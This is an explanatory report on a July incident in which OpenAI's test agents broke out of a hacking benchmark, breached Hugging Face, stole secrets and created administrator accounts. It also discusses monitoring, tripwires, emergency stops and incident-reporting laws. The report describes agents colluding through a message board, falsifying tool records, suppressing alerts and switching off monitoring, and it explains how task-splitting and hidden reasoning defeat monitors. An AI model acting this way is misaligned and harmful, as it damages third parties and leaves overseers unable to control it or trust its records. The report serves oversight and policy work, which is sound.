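OpenAI reports no alert between 7 July, when it restarted its cybersecurity tests, and 19 July. Its network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet on 9 July, but apparently nobody followed this up. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected any of OpenAI's data.

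At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the package store. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents did much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems. They stole 956 secrets at 14:43, according to OpenAI's table of events, and created a new administrator account at 16:48.

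OpenAI did not suspect a connection with Hugging Face until 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in an outside storage account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response. It had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package store. The two companies had been investigating the same attack, and OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

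Early on 20 July, responders shut down six programs that agents had started in OpenAI's cluster and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They then blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, and the company had locked away the model files. But the company did not stop all training and use of the research model until 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family. It took more than a week to find every version that was still running, even with the whole company alert to the problem.

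### Reading agents' reasoning and watching shared services

Before July, OpenAI monitored chains of thought mainly in agents that helped its staff write code. It has since extended this monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and it aims to cover all work in which a model has tools. The monitors are meant to detect signs of misconduct such as deception, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get round security. There were many such signs in July, because agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that nobody had authorised the attack.

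An agent's reasoning can also make a harmful action look acceptable, as when Mythos 5 convinced itself that a real software maintainer was simulated. Operators therefore need to watch what agents do to the systems they share. OpenAI is adding sensors to its machines and standardising its records of network traffic and account changes. It is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that trigger an alarm when an agent touches them. An operator might, for instance, plant a fake password that no legitimate task requires. The alarm does not depend on whether the agent reasoned honestly, or in words at all.

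Even a simple count of activity might have exposed the message board, because agents were soon posting hundreds of messages an hour. If agents rarely added anything to the store in ordinary use, someone could have noticed the change without reading the messages.

### Looking for patterns across agents

Reviewing agents one at a time can miss a joint plan. Anderson cites research by Makins and colleagues showing that monitoring each agent's record separately fails when an attacker divides a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. The hackers behind GTG-1002 divided their task this way to get past Anthropic's safeguards. As far as Anderson knows, all current monitoring reviews each agent's record separately.

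Monitoring a whole group of agents can reveal changes that are easy to miss when reviewing one agent at a time. Suppose that 1,000 agents take a test, and each has a 1% chance of leaving an odd file in a shared store for some innocent reason. A reviewer who sees one such file will probably dismiss it. Across the group, the operator should expect about 10 such files, and rarely more than 20 if the agents act independently. Sixty agents leaving one on the same day would therefore be a sign that something has changed.

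The change may still be innocent. Copies of one model tend to react alike, so a broken tool could lead all 60 to try the same workaround without communicating. Operators can use a count like this to decide when to investigate, and the investigator must then check whether agents read one another's files and acted on them.

### Monitors from a different model family

If the monitor is itself an AI model, whatever made the agents misbehave may affect it too. Anderson argues that monitors should always run on a different model from the agents, and ideally on one from a different family. Monitors usually do run on a different model, but using one from a different family is less common. He is concerned because copies of a model tend to fail together, and because nobody knows whether a bad idea that spreads among agents could reach their monitors.

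The AI analysts that Wijk and colleagues used ran on the same model as some of the attackers, which may help explain why they often adopted the agents' viewpoint. But the team did not compare them with analysts from another model family, which might have made the same mistake. A developer may also be reluctant to let a competitor's model read the reasoning of an unreleased one. It could instead run a downloadable model on its own computers, though that monitor might be less capable than the agents.

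Anderson also doubts adding more monitors will solve the problem if training continues to reward the behaviour they are meant to detect. Agents may then learn to misbehave more subtly, or to collude to hide from the monitors. OpenAI faces this risk because it plans to discourage misaligned behaviour during training by using other models to score it. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping some monitors out of training, so that agents get no direct practice at passing their checks. Anderson thinks agents might learn to evade monitors even without being trained directly against them.

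### Deciding when to stop a test

OpenAI aims for its system to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, the system pages them at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

If staff had met these targets on 19 July, they would have paused the tests by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets. On 27 June, staff understood what was happening and let it continue, so the problem was their decision more than their speed. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the test if the alert counted as severe, since it was plainly not a false alarm.

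OpenAI plans to escalate when agents make unauthorised contact with each other, including across separate runs. Other triggers will include attempts to get round OpenAI's own barriers or another company's security. In August the company was still deciding how serious each kind of behaviour was and what response it required. The threshold for contact will be hard to set. Stopping a training run over every stray note might halt many runs for little reason. But the first message board grew from one agent's request for a missing file, which would probably have seemed trivial at the time.

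Alarms are useful only if staff can take them seriously. As another invented example, suppose a company runs 50,000 agents a day, 10 of which do something dangerous. Its monitor catches 90% of the dangerous agents and wrongly flags 0.2% of the others. Staff would then receive 9 real alarms and about 100 false ones:

$$\frac{9}{9 + 100} \approx 8\%.$$

If each alarm took half an hour to check, staff would spend about 55 hours a day checking alarms, and more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Staff could easily start to dismiss them too quickly. OpenAI has set a strict rule for pausing work, but its report gives no false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot judge whether staff can follow the rule.

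When agents share what they find, stopping one may achieve little because others can continue with its notes and credentials. OpenAI is therefore building a tool that can halt every run of a particular test, type of agent or type of work at once. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages don't respond. The company plans to specify who may pause or end work and who must take part in a response. In Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, the role of safety lead similarly gave one agent clear responsibility.

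### What OpenAI's claims rest on

OpenAI says that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents were explicit in their reasoning. But OpenAI publishes no data to support it, and does not identify the activity that would have raised the alarm or say how many July transcripts it tested the monitor on.

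The claim is also modest, because the agents reached the internet three days before they obtained Hugging Face's first secrets. A monitor could have missed the first two days of forbidden activity and still given more than a day's warning. OpenAI improved its methods for finding this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so a fairer test would use incidents that the developers had not seen when they built the monitor. Paging the security team would have helped only if someone had then stopped the tests, which the staff on call on 27 June chose not to do.

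OpenAI's other claim is that product settings can cut agents' tendency to break into other systems over a hundredfold. The evidence comes from a test it created after the incident, in which models attempt ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and its statement that the rate "can" fall this far may describe the best result. It credits ChatGPT's settings in one passage and those of Codex, its programming agent, in another. It doesn't report the rates or the number of runs.

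The number of runs matters because demonstrating a very low rate takes many of them. If half of the agents misbehaved under research settings, a hundredfold fall would bring the rate to 0.5%. To be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than that, OpenAI would need about 600 runs with no compromises. If only 3% misbehaved at first, which is closer to the share of July's agents that attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI would need about 10,000 such runs to show the same hundredfold fall.

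OpenAI does not say whether the agents in this test could find a message board. If each worked alone, the result is weak evidence of how product settings would affect an agent that finds hundreds of others already attacking. The July agents were not running with product settings, so safer products would not have prevented the breach.

OpenAI reports a similar result for a tool in which a second model reviews agent actions that require special permission. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July record that the company tested. This is encouraging because the reviewer can block an action before the agent carries it out. But it reviews actions individually, so it could still miss a plan that several agents had divided among themselves.

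### Limits of records and visible reasoning

Monitors also depend on accurate records, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered tool records in about 7% of the transcripts they examined.

Visible reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reports that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. A chain-of-thought monitor that would have caught July's unusually frank agents might therefore miss later models that make the same plan. AISI concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

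*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports two OpenAI findings that Bonta cites against the company. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later, it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The agents of 19 July had already obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Monitors and emergency stops therefore need to run on systems that the agents cannot reach, even with stolen administrator rights.

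### Legal duties to report incidents

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will allow only 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither law is likely to cover a case like the Hugging Face breach.

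Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that both laws and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same way. New York's shorter deadline therefore will not bring more kinds of incident within the law. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and nobody has reported any injury from the breach. The remaining category concerns models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, and a case must meet all three of the category's requirements.

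| Requirement | Reasons to think the breach met it | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deception against its developer's controls or monitoring | Agents falsified records to fool the scorer | OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers |
| The deception did not come from a test designed to elicit it | ExploitGym measures hacking skill, not deception | The agents were taking a test that rewarded them for getting past security |
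| The incident showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe | OpenAI called the agents' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape" | The financial harm was limited, and nobody was hurt |

Arnold and Llerena consider the third requirement the hardest to meet. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the theft of test data and source code falls far short of that. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before the falsified records became public, so the evidence of deception is stronger now.

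California's government decided that the law did not apply. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He too spoke before OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues published their reports.

The deadlines would have made little difference in July. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July and disclosed this the next day, sooner than either law would have required if the deadlines were counted from 20 July. A duty to report unsanctioned contact between agents could have mattered more. Staff identified the message board on 27 June. Counted from that date, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, well before the attack. The 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, when agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems.

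A report would not necessarily have warned Hugging Face or anyone else outside the government, because SB 53, in the text published by CounselStack, exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. Arnold and Llerena write that existing laws require reports to include little more than a date and a short summary. OpenAI's voluntary report in August contained far more.

They propose that developers should have to report unexpected dangerous capabilities and security failures even when nobody has been harmed. Under current laws, a developer may not know whether it must report until it establishes that a model deceived it or that the risk of catastrophe has risen, which often requires an investigation. A broader duty would produce many reports of minor events, so they suggest giving companies longer deadlines for most incidents and letting them combine reports. OpenAI itself has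 asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Bonta's lawsuit relies on California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It also gives some idea of how much voluntary disclosure can leave out. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The numbers do not show how serious the undisclosed incidents were. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report them unless they involved injuries or met all three requirements for deception.
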